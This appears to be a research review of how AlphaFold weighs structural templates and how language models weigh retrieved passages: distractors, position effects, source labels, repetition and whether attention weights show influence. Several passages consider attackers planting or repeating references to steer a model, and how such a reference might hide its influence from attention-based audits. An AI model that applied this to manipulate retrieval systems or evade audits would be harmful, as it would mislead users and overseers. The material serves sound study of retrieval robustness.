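Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, extended the system to complexes of proteins with other molecules. According to *The Illustrated AlphaFold*, the new version no longer computes attention weights across templates. It adds each template to a copy of the pair representation, runs the sum through a stack of layers, and takes a plain average of the results:

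$$u_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} v_{s,ij}$$

With four templates, each has a weight of 0.25 at every residue pair. The template that had a weight of 0.71 in the example above can't get more than 0.25, and neither can a misleading one.

Templates can still differ in influence when the average weights them equally. The layers before the average process each template together with the network's existing information about the target protein, so they could learn to output a weak signal for a template that conflicts with that information. The formula doesn't show whether they do, so this has to be tested. Equal weights are easy to audit, but in this design they are almost no help in identifying which template mattered.

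### The alignment as competing evidence

Templates compete with the alignment, which also carries information about the protein's shape. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one tends to favour a compensating mutation in the other. Across many related sequences, these paired changes reveal which residues are close together.

The number of sequences in the alignment, called its depth, affects how much the templates matter. According to UVA Research Computing, AlphaFold 2 loses significant accuracy when the search finds fewer than 30 sequences. *A Model-Centric Review of Deep Learning for Protein Design* (2025) describes templates as particularly valuable for regions that the alignment covers poorly.

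In *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models*, Obendorf, Doering and colleagues (2026) removed each kind of evidence in turn from several current predictors. They measured error as the typical distance between the predicted and true positions of the protein's backbone, in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre). For a serotonin receptor, templates could replace the whole alignment. AlphaFold 3 had an error of 1.38 Å with its recommended settings, 1.40 Å with chosen templates and no alignment, and 7.00 Å with neither.

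Two other predictors did well on the same receptor without either source, with errors of 1.09 Å for Boltz-2 and 1.51 Å for Chai-1. How much a system relies on its references evidently depends on the model, even among models built for the same task.

When the two sources disagree, the model tends to follow the alignment if it is deep. Obendorf and colleagues report an earlier result by Heo and Feig on receptors that switch between an active and an inactive shape. Templates in the desired shape reliably determined the predicted shape when the alignment was shallow or absent, but were not enough to produce it when the alignment was deep. A deep alignment should therefore give some protection against a misleading template, and proteins with few known relatives would have the least protection.

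### Can the network recognise a bad template?

*State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) tested this directly with a method called AF2Rank. The method gives AlphaFold 2 a protein's sequence and one decoy as its template, but no alignment. A decoy is a computer-generated candidate structure that may be nearly right or badly wrong. The test used 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each.

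AlphaFold outputs two estimates of its own accuracy, pLDDT for local detail and pTM for the overall fold. Both refer to the structure that the network produces, which need not resemble the template. Roney and Ovchinnikov therefore multiplied the two by the TM-score between the decoy and the output:

$$\text{score} = \text{pLDDT} \times \text{pTM} \times \text{TM}(\text{decoy}, \text{output})$$

If both confidence estimates are 0.9 and the output stays close to the decoy, with a TM-score of 0.95, the decoy scores 0.77. If the estimates are the same but the output moves far from the decoy, to a TM-score of 0.5, the decoy scores 0.41.

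This score ranked the decoys accurately, with an average rank correlation of 0.925 with their true quality, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. DeepAccNet, a network built for this purpose, reached 0.831, and the energy function of the Rosetta modelling software reached 0.760. The highest-scoring decoy for each protein had an average TM-score of 0.933 to the true structure. The method also beat every entrant in the corresponding part of the CASP14 prediction contest, which used the 150 best automated submissions for each protein as decoys.

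Without a template or alignment, AlphaFold's own predictions for the 133 proteins averaged a TM-score of only 0.408, so the network could judge structures that it was unable to find by itself. Roney and Ovchinnikov take this as evidence that it has learned something like an energy function, which measures how well a sequence fits a shape, and that it needs the alignment mainly to locate the right region to search.

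Each decoy in this experiment was the only template, so the softmax over templates always gave it a weight of 1. The network's confidence still rose and fell with the decoy's quality, so AlphaFold 2's assessment of a template can vary widely while the template's attention weight stays fixed.

However, this result depended on hiding the decoy's amino acid sequence. In early trials, Roney and Ovchinnikov found that AlphaFold became overconfident in a decoy whose sequence closely matched the target's, so they replaced the decoy's sequence with blanks and removed most side-chain atoms, which could have revealed it. In ordinary use, a template keeps its sequence, and the search prefers templates whose sequences match the target's. The match that gets a template retrieved can therefore also inflate AlphaFold's confidence in it, so AF2Rank's figures are probably too favourable for normal operation.

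### Steering a prediction by choosing its templates

Some researchers choose templates to get a particular shape. Much of this work concerns G-protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs), proteins in the cell membrane that pass signals into the cell and are common drug targets. GPCRs have active and inactive states, and *DeorphaNN* notes that AlphaFold 2 tends to predict the inactive one.

Sala, Hildebrand and Meiler (2023), in *Biasing AlphaFold2 to predict GPCRs and kinases*, automated the choice of templates. For six receptors, their program kept only templates that a public database labels as active, gave AlphaFold 2 the best four, and cut the alignment to a few dozen sequences at most. They compared 50 models per receptor with results from methods that used only the alignment or only templates.

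The hardest case was the beta-1 adrenergic receptor, because its inactive structure was in AlphaFold's training data. Both methods that relied on the alignment alone missed the active state completely. The methods with active templates predicted it with an average error of 0.5 Å in the helices that cross the membrane and 1 Å in the loops between them. Four well-chosen templates had overridden the network's learned bias toward the inactive state. Sala and colleagues add that these templates happened to fit the target very closely, so other receptors may be harder to steer.

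Templates had less control over the predicted shape of a kinase, an enzyme that can also switch shape. One model out of 50 had the enzyme's activation loop in the "out" position when the templates were unfiltered, but a substantial number did when the templates were chosen for that feature. The position of a nearby helix was easier to control. Sala and colleagues suspect that the loop was harder to control because of the mix of structures in the training data.

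They also tested the usual ranking of templates by sequence similarity. For one receptor, they removed the alignment wherever templates covered the protein, then compared the four inactive templates closest in sequence with random draws of four from the wider pool of inactive templates. The random draws gave more accurate models, so the most similar references were not the most useful, though this result comes from a single receptor.

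Obendorf and colleagues tried the same kind of steering on newer predictors, using structures released after the models' training data ended. The table gives AlphaFold 3's errors for two receptors in their active state. The inner segment faces the inside of the cell, where active and inactive shapes differ most. For the custom inputs, the researchers filtered the alignments and chose templates to match the state.

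| Alignment and templates | Delta-opioid receptor, whole (Å) | Its inner segment (Å) | Adenosine A2A receptor, whole (Å) | Its inner segment (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 3.45 | 6.47 | 1.27 | 2.44 |
| Custom alignment, no templates | 3.44 | 6.51 | 2.03 | 3.85 |
| Custom alignment, custom templates | 2.63 | 2.19 | 2.07 | 3.89 |
| No alignment, custom templates | 2.52 | 4.35 | 1.47 | 2.99 |
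| Neither | 9.15 | 5.71 | 6.25 | 3.56 |

On the opioid receptor, adding the templates to the custom alignment cut the error in the inner segment from 6.51 to 2.19 Å. On the adenosine receptor, the same step changed nothing, and the custom inputs did worse than the recommended settings. Templates hardly changed the predictions of Boltz-2 and Chai-1 on the opioid receptor, where the error in the inner segment stayed above 5.6 Å regardless of the templates. Each figure is also for the best of several samples, picked by comparison with the known structure, which a user would not have. Templates can steer a prediction, but an operator can't count on this for a given protein and model.

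It is nevertheless in routine use. *GPCRdb in 2025* describes a public database that offers both states of every human GPCR. AlphaFold 2 models one state using all the available templates, and a version restricted to templates in the other state models that state. *DeorphaNN* uses predicted active structures as templates for new predictions, which helped it distinguish molecules that activate a receptor from those that don't. Because these templates are themselves model outputs, an error in one could carry over into the next prediction.

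### Wrong, mismatched and adversarial templates

These experiments cover two ways a template can mislead. A wrong template shows a shape that the protein does not take, as the poor decoys in AF2Rank do. The network's confidence is a good way to detect these, at least when the sequence is blanked out. The network can also repair some imperfect templates. *Enhanced antibody-antigen structure prediction from molecular docking using AlphaFold2* describes how Terwilliger and colleagues turned rough models based on experimental data into highly accurate ones by running AlphaFold repeatedly and feeding each prediction back in as a template.

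A mismatched template shows a real shape of the protein or its relatives, but in a different state from the one the user is asking about. Confidence is a poor guide here because the sequence does fit that shape. Sala and colleagues found that pTM usually identified the better models within one method, but often failed to show which method came closer to the active state. For the protein RfaH, which has two entirely different folds, *Exploration of the structural and functional diversity in the metamorphic RfaH subfamily* reports an AF2Rank test on 7,450 decoys that counted both folds as correct. Accepting only one fold would have counted good structures as errors.

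An adversarial template would be one that someone made or placed to change a prediction. None of these studies tested one or reported an attack through templates. The steering results show that the choice of references can change the predicted shape, but the user made that choice and also controlled the alignment. An outsider would need a way to supply a template, most obviously through a file that the user takes from elsewhere. For example, OpenFold documents an option to give its OpenFold3 predictor template files directly, without an alignment.

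One experiment by Roney and Ovchinnikov comes closer to an adversarial test than the decoys do, although its purpose was to improve predictions. They used one copy of AlphaFold to generate templates for a second copy and adjusted them step by step to raise the second copy's confidence. The search clearly improved the prediction for 50 of 123 proteins, and the failures they describe had low confidence as well as low accuracy. This suggests that confidence is not easy to inflate, since otherwise the search should have ended in wrong structures with high confidence. But the search could only reach structures that AlphaFold itself would produce, and it did not aim for a particular wrong shape, as an attacker would.

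## Similarity, relevance and reliability

The templates closest to a protein in sequence did not always have the right shape, and passages of text can fail in more ways than templates can. A retriever ranks passages by similarity, but the user needs them to be relevant and reliable, meaning that their claims are true. Four cases show how a passage can have some of these properties without the others.

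| Question | Passage | Similar? | Relevant? | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was Abraham Lincoln born? | His eldest son, Robert Todd Lincoln, was born on August 1, 1843 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which team does Robert Griffin III play for? | He plays for the Baltimore Ravens (written before the team released him) | Yes | Yes | Not any more |
| Where did Michael Jordan study? (from a basketball fan) | A biography of the computer scientist Michael I. Jordan | Yes | No | Yes |
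| Which planet is known as the Red Planet? | A satirical news item in which Saturn wins the title from Mars in a vote | Yes | Yes | No |

The Lincoln example comes from *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025). *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports the Griffin case, which was found in its test data. The accepted answer was that he was a free agent, but the standard copy of Wikipedia for those questions still listed him with the Ravens. A model that used the passage faithfully would be marked wrong.

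*HoH* (2025), a benchmark on outdated information, reports that adding an outdated passage to a current one substantially lowered accuracy. When models received only the outdated passage, they often gave confident wrong answers, and the risk was greater than with no relevant passage.

### What a similarity score picks up

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the presence of an answer affects a retriever's score, using 250 questions built from Wikipedia articles in which exactly one sentence contained the answer. One test compared two versions of each article, one opening with the answer sentence and the other with a sentence that named the subject but left out the answer. The best retrievers scored the version with the answer higher, so training had given them some sensitivity to answers. Contriever, which was trained without labelled questions,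 scored that version lower.

A harder test combined several features that raise similarity scores. In each pair, one document gave the subject's name twice and added a sentence that did not answer the question. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. For a question about who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the document without the answer mentioned the game's mixed reviews, while the other named Ubisoft in the middle of a text about a Nigerian town. Eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs.

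Few real passages are that badly diluted, so ordinary search should fail much less often. But the retrievers also favoured each feature separately, giving higher scores to documents that were short, had the answer near the beginning, or spelled names exactly as in the question. Fayyaz and colleagues think short documents do well because most retrievers compress a whole passage into one vector, where unrelated text dilutes the answer.

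Better training data can correct at least one of these preferences. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) reports that retrievers trained on answers from one part of a passage became best at finding answers in that part. A retriever trained on balanced data performed almost equally well wherever the answer was and had the best overall results.

Code search also has a gap between similarity and relevance. A programmer describes a change and wants the files to edit. According to *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), an embedding-based retriever ranked a test file first for 59% of a curated set of such queries, compared with 34% for a tuned version of BM25. Whether a test file counts as a mistake depends on how the benchmark defines relevance, and many benchmarks take that definition from records made for another purpose, such as the list of files in a past change.

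The retriever's score does not measure whether a passage is true. If someone changes one name in a passage and makes it false, most of the text that the retriever compares with the question stays the same.

### Distracting passages

An irrelevant passage may be harmless, or it may pull the model towards a wrong answer. To measure the difference, Amiraz and colleagues gave a model a question q with one irrelevant passage p, and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain an answer. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model does something else:

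$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - p^{\text{LLM}}(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

If the model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.1, the distracting effect is 0.9. Amiraz and colleagues call a passage with an effect above 0.8 a hard distractor and one with an effect below 0.2 a weak distractor.

They then put distractors in the prompt next to the passage with the right answer. Across seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, a weak distractor lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by 0.5 to 5.4 points and a hard one by 5.9 to 11.5 points. Size helped only a little, and the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, still fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with a hard distractor.

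To see what makes a passage distracting, they also had a language model write four kinds of distractor. Passages on a related topic, like the one about Lincoln's son, had the least effect. The most distracting kind, on average, gave a wrong answer with a warning that it was uncertain. In one example, the question was which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the right answer was *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor said that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, answered with that film, although the correct passage was also in its prompt.

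That result is worrying for satire, which usually has no statement that its claims are false. But the larger models did better on this passage. Its distracting effect was 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B.

*Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) presents RAGuard, a benchmark for political fact-checking that sorts evidence into supporting, misleading and unrelated. It defines "misleading" by the effect on language models, so a passage that fools no human reader can still count as misleading. Because the labels depend on the model, they could go out of date as models improve. Amiraz and colleagues found that models largely agree on which passages are more distracting than others, so a ranking of passages by how distracting they are may stay accurate longer than the labels.

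Stronger retrieval made irrelevant passages more distracting. Higher-ranked irrelevant passages were more distracting than lower-ranked ones, and the effect grew when a second model reordered the initial results to improve them. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* that when the retriever used embeddings, the top ten passages included at least one hard distractor for over 60% of questions. This makes sense, since a passage that looks like an answer to one network will often look like an answer to another.

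### Why random passages seemed to help

*The Power of Noise* (2024) reported that adding random Wikipedia passages to a prompt could make answers more accurate, which is odd if irrelevant text harms accuracy. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated its experiments in *The Powerless Noise* and got the same results.

With only the right passage in the prompt, Llama 2 answered 56.5% of questions correctly. Adding one distractor before that passage lowered accuracy to 42.8%, while adding fourteen random passages there raised it slightly, to 58.7%. So part of the conflict comes from using "noise" for both passages about the question's subject and unrelated passages.

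The rest came from the test's settings. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, offered a code for "no answer", and cut off the output after 15 tokens. Models often used up those 15 tokens on an introduction or gave the code when the answer was in the prompt. Llama 3 scored 14.6% with the right passage alone, but 73.6% of its outputs in that condition were placeholder text, such as a blank line to fill in. It scored 68.7% with twelve random passages added, which made the noise look far more helpful than it was.

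Mazuryk and colleagues then used each model's normal chat format, dropped the length instruction and the "no answer" code, and allowed 100 tokens. Llama 3 now scored 87.0% with the right passage alone and 85.1% when fourteen random ones were added. The other four models also stayed level or lost a few points. With a differently worded instruction, Qwen 2.5 still gained about two points from the random passages.

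These revised tests always put the right passage directly before the question. The original work had also found gains from adding random passages to ordinary search results, and Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced that finding only with the original prompt. Their results are good evidence that random text has little effect on a model that already has the right passage and enough room to answer, but they don't establish how random text affects a model that has to find the answer in mixed search results.

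### Position in the prompt

Liu and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on position. They gave the model 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, each with one passage that contained the answer and 9, 19 or 29 retrieved passages that didn't, and varied only the position of the passage with the answer. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when that passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. It scored 56.1% with no passages at all, which is better than it did when the right passage came tenth.

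Even in 2023 the size of this effect depended on the model. Claude 1.3 stayed between 55.9% and 60.1% in the same test, and the smallest Llama 2 models favoured only the end of the prompt.

Cuconasu and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with five passages and added hard distractors. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B, averaged over three sets of questions.

| Other passages | Right passage 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
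|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak distractors only | 80.8% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| A hard distractor in 3rd place | 75.1% | 73.8% | – | 72.4% | 76.7% |
| A hard distractor in 5th place | 72.9% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 73.2% | – |

Accuracy still dips when the right passage is in the middle of the prompt, but moving that passage changes accuracy by at most 3.7 points in the top row. Adding a hard distractor lowers accuracy by 5 to 8 points. Distractors, like right passages, have more effect at the beginning and end of the prompt.

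In ordinary retrieval, these effects largely cancel out. Cuconasu and colleagues took the top five passages from a real retriever and tried five orders, including one that put the highest-ranked passages where the model used them best. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy stayed between 74.3% and 75.5%, and no order was significantly better than a random one for any model they tested. They argue that relevant passages and hard distractors both tend to rank near the top, so an order that favours one also favours the other. They tested only short factual questions, and the effects might not cancel out in longer tasks or when an attacker controls one of the passages.

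Two papers from 2026 disagree on whether earlier or later references influence answers more. *Lost at the End* (2026) reports that the earliest references dominate when models answer questions about images. *The Cost of Context* (2026) tested two medical models that read images and reports that their answers shared the most wording with the final part of the retrieved text. Shared wording is only a rough sign of use, since a model can rely on a passage without copying its words.

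*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) fitted a weight to each reference position by predicting the political or gender bias of an output from the bias of the references. The weights were high at both ends of the reference list for Mistral and more even for Qwen. Each position mattered less as the number of references grew. Some weights were negative in the gender experiment with five references, which would mean that a biased document pushed the output toward the opposite bias. A simple sum over references evidently misses some effects of combining them in one prompt.

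### Wording, confidence and stated authority

Two references in equally good positions can still contradict each other. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) examined this using disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and real web pages that support opposite answers. It looked for features of a page that correlated with the model giving that page's answer, then edited pages to check the effect of those features.

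A page's relevance to the question mattered most. Adding a line that said the page was about the question substantially raised its win rate, although the line contained no evidence. Scientific references and a confident tone, which might persuade a human reader, had a neutral or slightly negative effect. These results are for models from 2024 or earlier. The later finding that hedged wrong answers are highly distracting is consistent with them, because it also suggests that tone matters little.

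Named sources have a different effect. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of contradictory tables about invented people, places and products. The two tables in a pair differed in one fact, such as a person's nationality, and both versions were plausible. Because the subjects were invented, the models could not know the answer from training. Using plain tables removed differences in style, and showing each pair in both orders balanced out the effect of position.

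The researchers compared a model's answers with and without source labels. If $P(A)$ is the probability that the model picks the fact in table A, the preference for the source of table A over that of table B is

$$\text{SP} = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables without sources})$$

If a model picks table A with probability 0.5 when the tables are unlabelled, and 0.7 when A is labelled as coming from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 0.2, the difference between the two probabilities.

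Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. All 13 tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects. The sources and the facts were both fictional, so the models were responding to labels such as "Civil Registry" that had no record of accuracy.

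Most models rarely declined to answer, even when one option said that the question could not be answered. Llama 3.1 8B gave that option a probability of 1.8% when the tables had sources. Qwen 2.5 32B gave it 45.8%, so declining is at least possible for some models.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is not a safe substitute for this kind of test. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, across 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 38 of them, the stated preference was the opposite of the one shown in the model's answers.

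### Repetition across references

Repetition overrode these preferences. Schuster and colleagues paired a government agency's claim with a contradictory one from social media, and varied how the social media claim appeared in the prompt.

| Social media claim | Average change in source preference | What the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | The social media claim |
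| One table that names both users | 6.2 points | The government claim |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | The social media claim |

The models responded mainly to how often a claim appeared, and much less to how many sources supported it. A real majority of two users had little effect when their claim appeared only once, while a single user who appeared twice had nearly as much effect as two users. Real collections contain many copies and near-copies of the same text, and an attacker could add more.

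Telling models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually didn't fully restore their original preferences. Training worked better. After Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer probabilities with and without a repeated table, and added a prompt about credibility, the effect of repeating an unattributed claim that conflicted with a government source fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points.

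The tables were exact copies, so deleting duplicates would have solved the problem here. On the open web, copies often have different wording, and it's hard to tell a paraphrase from independent confirmation. The test also forced the models to choose immediately. If they had been able to reason in writing first, they might have noticed that the two tables were the same.

### Conflict with what the model learned in training

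A reference may contradict an answer the model learned in training. *ClashEval* (2024) compared how models behaved when only the reference was right and when only the answer from training was right.

| Model | Followed a wrong reference over a right answer from training | Followed a right reference over a wrong answer from training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
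| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted right references equally often, but GPT-4o followed wrong ones almost twice as often as Claude Opus. A model can therefore be better at resisting wrong references without rejecting more right ones. Both models are now old, so the percentages should not be assumed to hold for current models.

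Amiraz and colleagues offer a newer piece of evidence, from an experiment in which they fine-tuned models on prompts full of hard distractors. On TriviaQA questions for which none of the five passages in the prompt was relevant, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.8% correctly before this training and 68.9% after it. The training used 800 questions from a different test set, so it can't have taught the model many of these answers. Most of them must already have been in its parameters, and the passages had kept the model from giving them. (Some of the gain may come from guessing where the untrained model declined to answer.)

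When the prompt included a relevant passage, the same model did slightly worse on Natural Questions, scoring 59.8%, compared with 62.4% after training on ordinary retrieved passages.

### The majority, the best source or the newest source

What should a model do when its references disagree? Following the majority works if errors are independent. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each of three references is right 70% of the time. The chance that at least two are right is

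$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

If two of the three are copies of the same page, however, they always outvote the third, so the majority is right only 70% of the time. The majority can also be wrong without any adversarial pages, because pages go out of date. The day after a team releases a player, almost every page about him still names that team.

Even the best source can be wrong if it is out of date. A team's official site may usually be the most reliable source on its players, but if nobody has updated it since last week, a fan's post from this morning is the better reference. The best source also depends on the subject. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, though a fixed rule ranking newspapers above individuals would have put *Pravda*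 first.

Trusting the newest source works for the released player, but it fails for the question about "On the Road Again", whose answer has not changed since 1980. A web page written today that repeats the popular mistake about *Smokey and the Bandit II* is newer than any record from the time.

Each rule therefore needs information that the others ignore. Dates matter most for facts that change, expertise matters when sources differ in what they could know, and counting how many sources agree makes sense only after removing copies. A model can't apply any of these rules if the prompt contains only 100-word passages without dates or origins, so the designer has to include them.

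All three rules fail in the Michael Jordan case, because both biographies can be true, current and well sourced. If the question doesn't make clear which man is meant, the system should give both answers and say which man each is about. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) tests this with its RAMDocs benchmark, where questions can have several valid answers and some of the documents supplied are false or irrelevant. A system has to keep every valid answer and drop the false ones. MADAM-RAG, the paper's proposed method, scored 34.4%.

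## Whether attention weight shows influence

When references disagree, an auditor wants to know which one the model followed. Attention weights are a tempting place to look, because the model computes them anyway. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The model builds its output from the values it attends to.
2. A reference that gets more attention contributes more to the output.
3. Therefore, the reference with the most attention decided the output.

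The conclusion is a claim about influence, so it implies what would happen if a reference were removed or altered. The auditor hasn't run that experiment, and the conclusion can be wrong even when the weights are accurate.

### One head and the whole model

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes a single attention head's output as a convex combination of values, which is a kind of weighted average. A position with a weight of zero therefore adds nothing to that head's output.

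But a model's output has other ingredients. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write the final state of a transformer as a running sum over its L layers:

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ is the embedding of the current token, $a^{(l)}$ is what attention adds in layer $l$, and $m^{(l)}$ is what that layer's feed-forward network adds. The feed-forward network works on each position separately with parameters learned in training, so it can contribute facts that no reference contains.

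A model can answer mostly from its parameters while attending to a reference that happens to agree. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage that correctly states that a certain command works in version 1.x of a programming library. If the model already knew this, removing the passage would hardly change its answer. The passage supports the answer but has almost no influence on it, and a high attention weight would not distinguish support from influence.

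### Large weights on small values

The premise that more attention means more contribution can fail even within one head. Position i adds the vector $w_i v_i$ to the head's output, and the length of that vector is $w_i \lVert v_i \rVert$. Norm-based analysis ranks positions by this product instead of by the weight alone (a norm is a vector's length). With made-up numbers for one token in each of three references:

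| Token in | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Reference B | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| Reference C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Reference A has twice the weight of reference B, but B adds a vector five times as long.

Direction matters as well as length. Suppose the model has to choose between "true" and "false", and let $\ell$ be the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". Chlenski and colleagues show that if removing a sentence changes the model's final state by $\Delta z$, then $\ell$ changes by

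$$\Delta \ell = \lVert \Delta z \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert \cos(\Delta z, u)$$

where $u$ is the direction that separates the two answers. A change at right angles to $u$ has no effect on the choice, however large it is. In their experiments, most of the cosines were near zero and the largest were around 0.4. Removing a sentence mostly changed things in the model's state that had little to do with the answer, so a long contribution vector is not proof of influence either.

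### Attention sinks

Softmax makes each attention head's weights sum to 1, even when nothing in the text is useful to that head. Trained models often put the spare weight on a few positions, called attention sinks, such as the marker at the start of the text.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured attention sinks in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It defined sinks as the start marker, the first 64 positions, line breaks, and any other position that took more than 5% of the weight in a stretch of text. Together they received 60% of all attention. This broad definition may have included some meaningful tokens.

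An experiment in the same paper suggests that heads don't use this weight to collect content. In the layers the researchers tested, the model did worse when they spread a head's sink weight evenly over the 64 most recent positions than when they switched the head off. Weight on a sink seems to keep a head's output small when it has no useful content to add.

Sinks can distort a comparison between references. If the instruction in a prompt is short, the first 64 positions include the opening of the first reference, which could then score high because of its position. A reference with many line breaks could also score high because of them.

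The weight on a sink can still indicate how relevant the retrieved set is as a whole. *AttnComp* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B either the top 20 documents for a question, documents from further down the ranking, or 20 random Wikipedia documents. Attention to the first token of the prompt rose as the documents became less relevant. An operator could use this rise to detect a failed search, but not to identify which document decided an answer.

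### What averaging hides

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows how much attention heads differ. The researchers gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model, a report on an American football game and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. The model answered 21 yards and added that he had made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report. Heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to text that seemed unrelated. When attention was averaged over all heads, a seemingly arbitrary token scored highest.

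Retrieval heads copy information directly from the context. An average over all heads counts them equally with heads that act as sinks. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) found six heads in one layer that carried the signal for the right document, and six others that acted as sinks and gave that document a share of 1/N among N documents. In the six useful heads, the median weight on the right document fell from 0.82 to 0.0018 as the collection grew to 10,000 documents. Including the sinks in the average would have hidden most of this fall.

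The useful heads are in different layers in different models. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) removed the most relevant sentence, measured how much each head's output changed, and found most of the useful heads in the higher layers of Qwen2 1.5B. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found them concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini and spread more evenly in Llama 3.1 8B. An auditor therefore can't assume that the layers chosen for one model will suit another.

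Averaging over all the tokens of a passage causes similar trouble. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) observe that only a few tokens in a text carry weights that reflect its importance. If a 130-token passage has three decisive tokens with weights of 0.05 and 127 others with weights of 0.0005, its average is about 0.0016. A passage with a weight of 0.002 on every token has a higher average, although none of its tokens stands out. Averaging only the top three tokens of each passage gives 0.05 for the first and 0.002 for the second.

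Attention also splits between references that would each be enough to produce the answer. Suppose there are ten references, each counted as one position for simplicity, and in some head one has a score of 3 and the other nine have 0. The first gets a weight of 0.69. If a second reference also has a score of 3, each of the two gets 0.42. Both now look less important, though each is still as able to produce the answer on its own. Removing one reference at a time can also understate their importance, since the remaining one can produce the same answer.

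### Content that has moved between references

When references share a prompt, the model's representations of later references can include content from earlier ones. Someone who reads only the final attention weights can therefore misjudge how much each reference influenced the output, and a small calculation shows how large the error can be.

Suppose an adversarial reference A comes before a harmless reference B. In one layer, the tokens of B draw 40% of their attention from A and 60% from B itself, while A attends only to itself. In the next layer, an answer token gives a weight of 0.7 to B, 0.1 to A and 0.2 to the instruction. B appears to lead A by seven to one. Following each share back through the earlier layer gives

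$$\text{A: } 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.38, \qquad \text{B: } 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$$

so the two are almost level. With more layers, A could overtake B without ever receiving much attention from the answer.

The question's tokens can also carry information from the references, because the question usually comes after all of them and can attend to each one. An answer token that attends mostly to the question may therefore be drawing on any reference in the prompt. Masking attention between documents would keep information from A out of B's tokens, but the question's tokens could still attend to both.

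Attention rollout tries to account for this movement. At each layer, it averages the heads and gives equal weight to that average and to the information each position carries forward unchanged. It then multiplies the results across layers. Chlenski and colleagues found that rollout scores had almost no correlation with plain averages and were no better at predicting the effects of removing text. Rollout still averages the heads and ignores the value vectors, so it addresses only one of the problems above.

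### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about whether attention weight shows influence before retrieval-augmented generation became common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes in each part of the input. The two were frequently uncorrelated. Jain and Wallace also found very different sets of attention weights that led to equivalent predictions.

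If two positions have the same value vector, an attention head's output is the same whether their weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. Someone who explained the output by pointing to the position with the larger weight would therefore give opposite explanations for the same output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test must take the whole model into account. They proposed four tests, including a comparison with uniform weights and a measure of how much results vary across random seeds. Misleading sets of weights did exist, but performed poorly in a simple diagnostic test. They concluded only that the earlier work had not disproved that attention is useful for explaining models. Their tests used recurrent networks, an older design, so neither side's results carry over automatically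 to current models.

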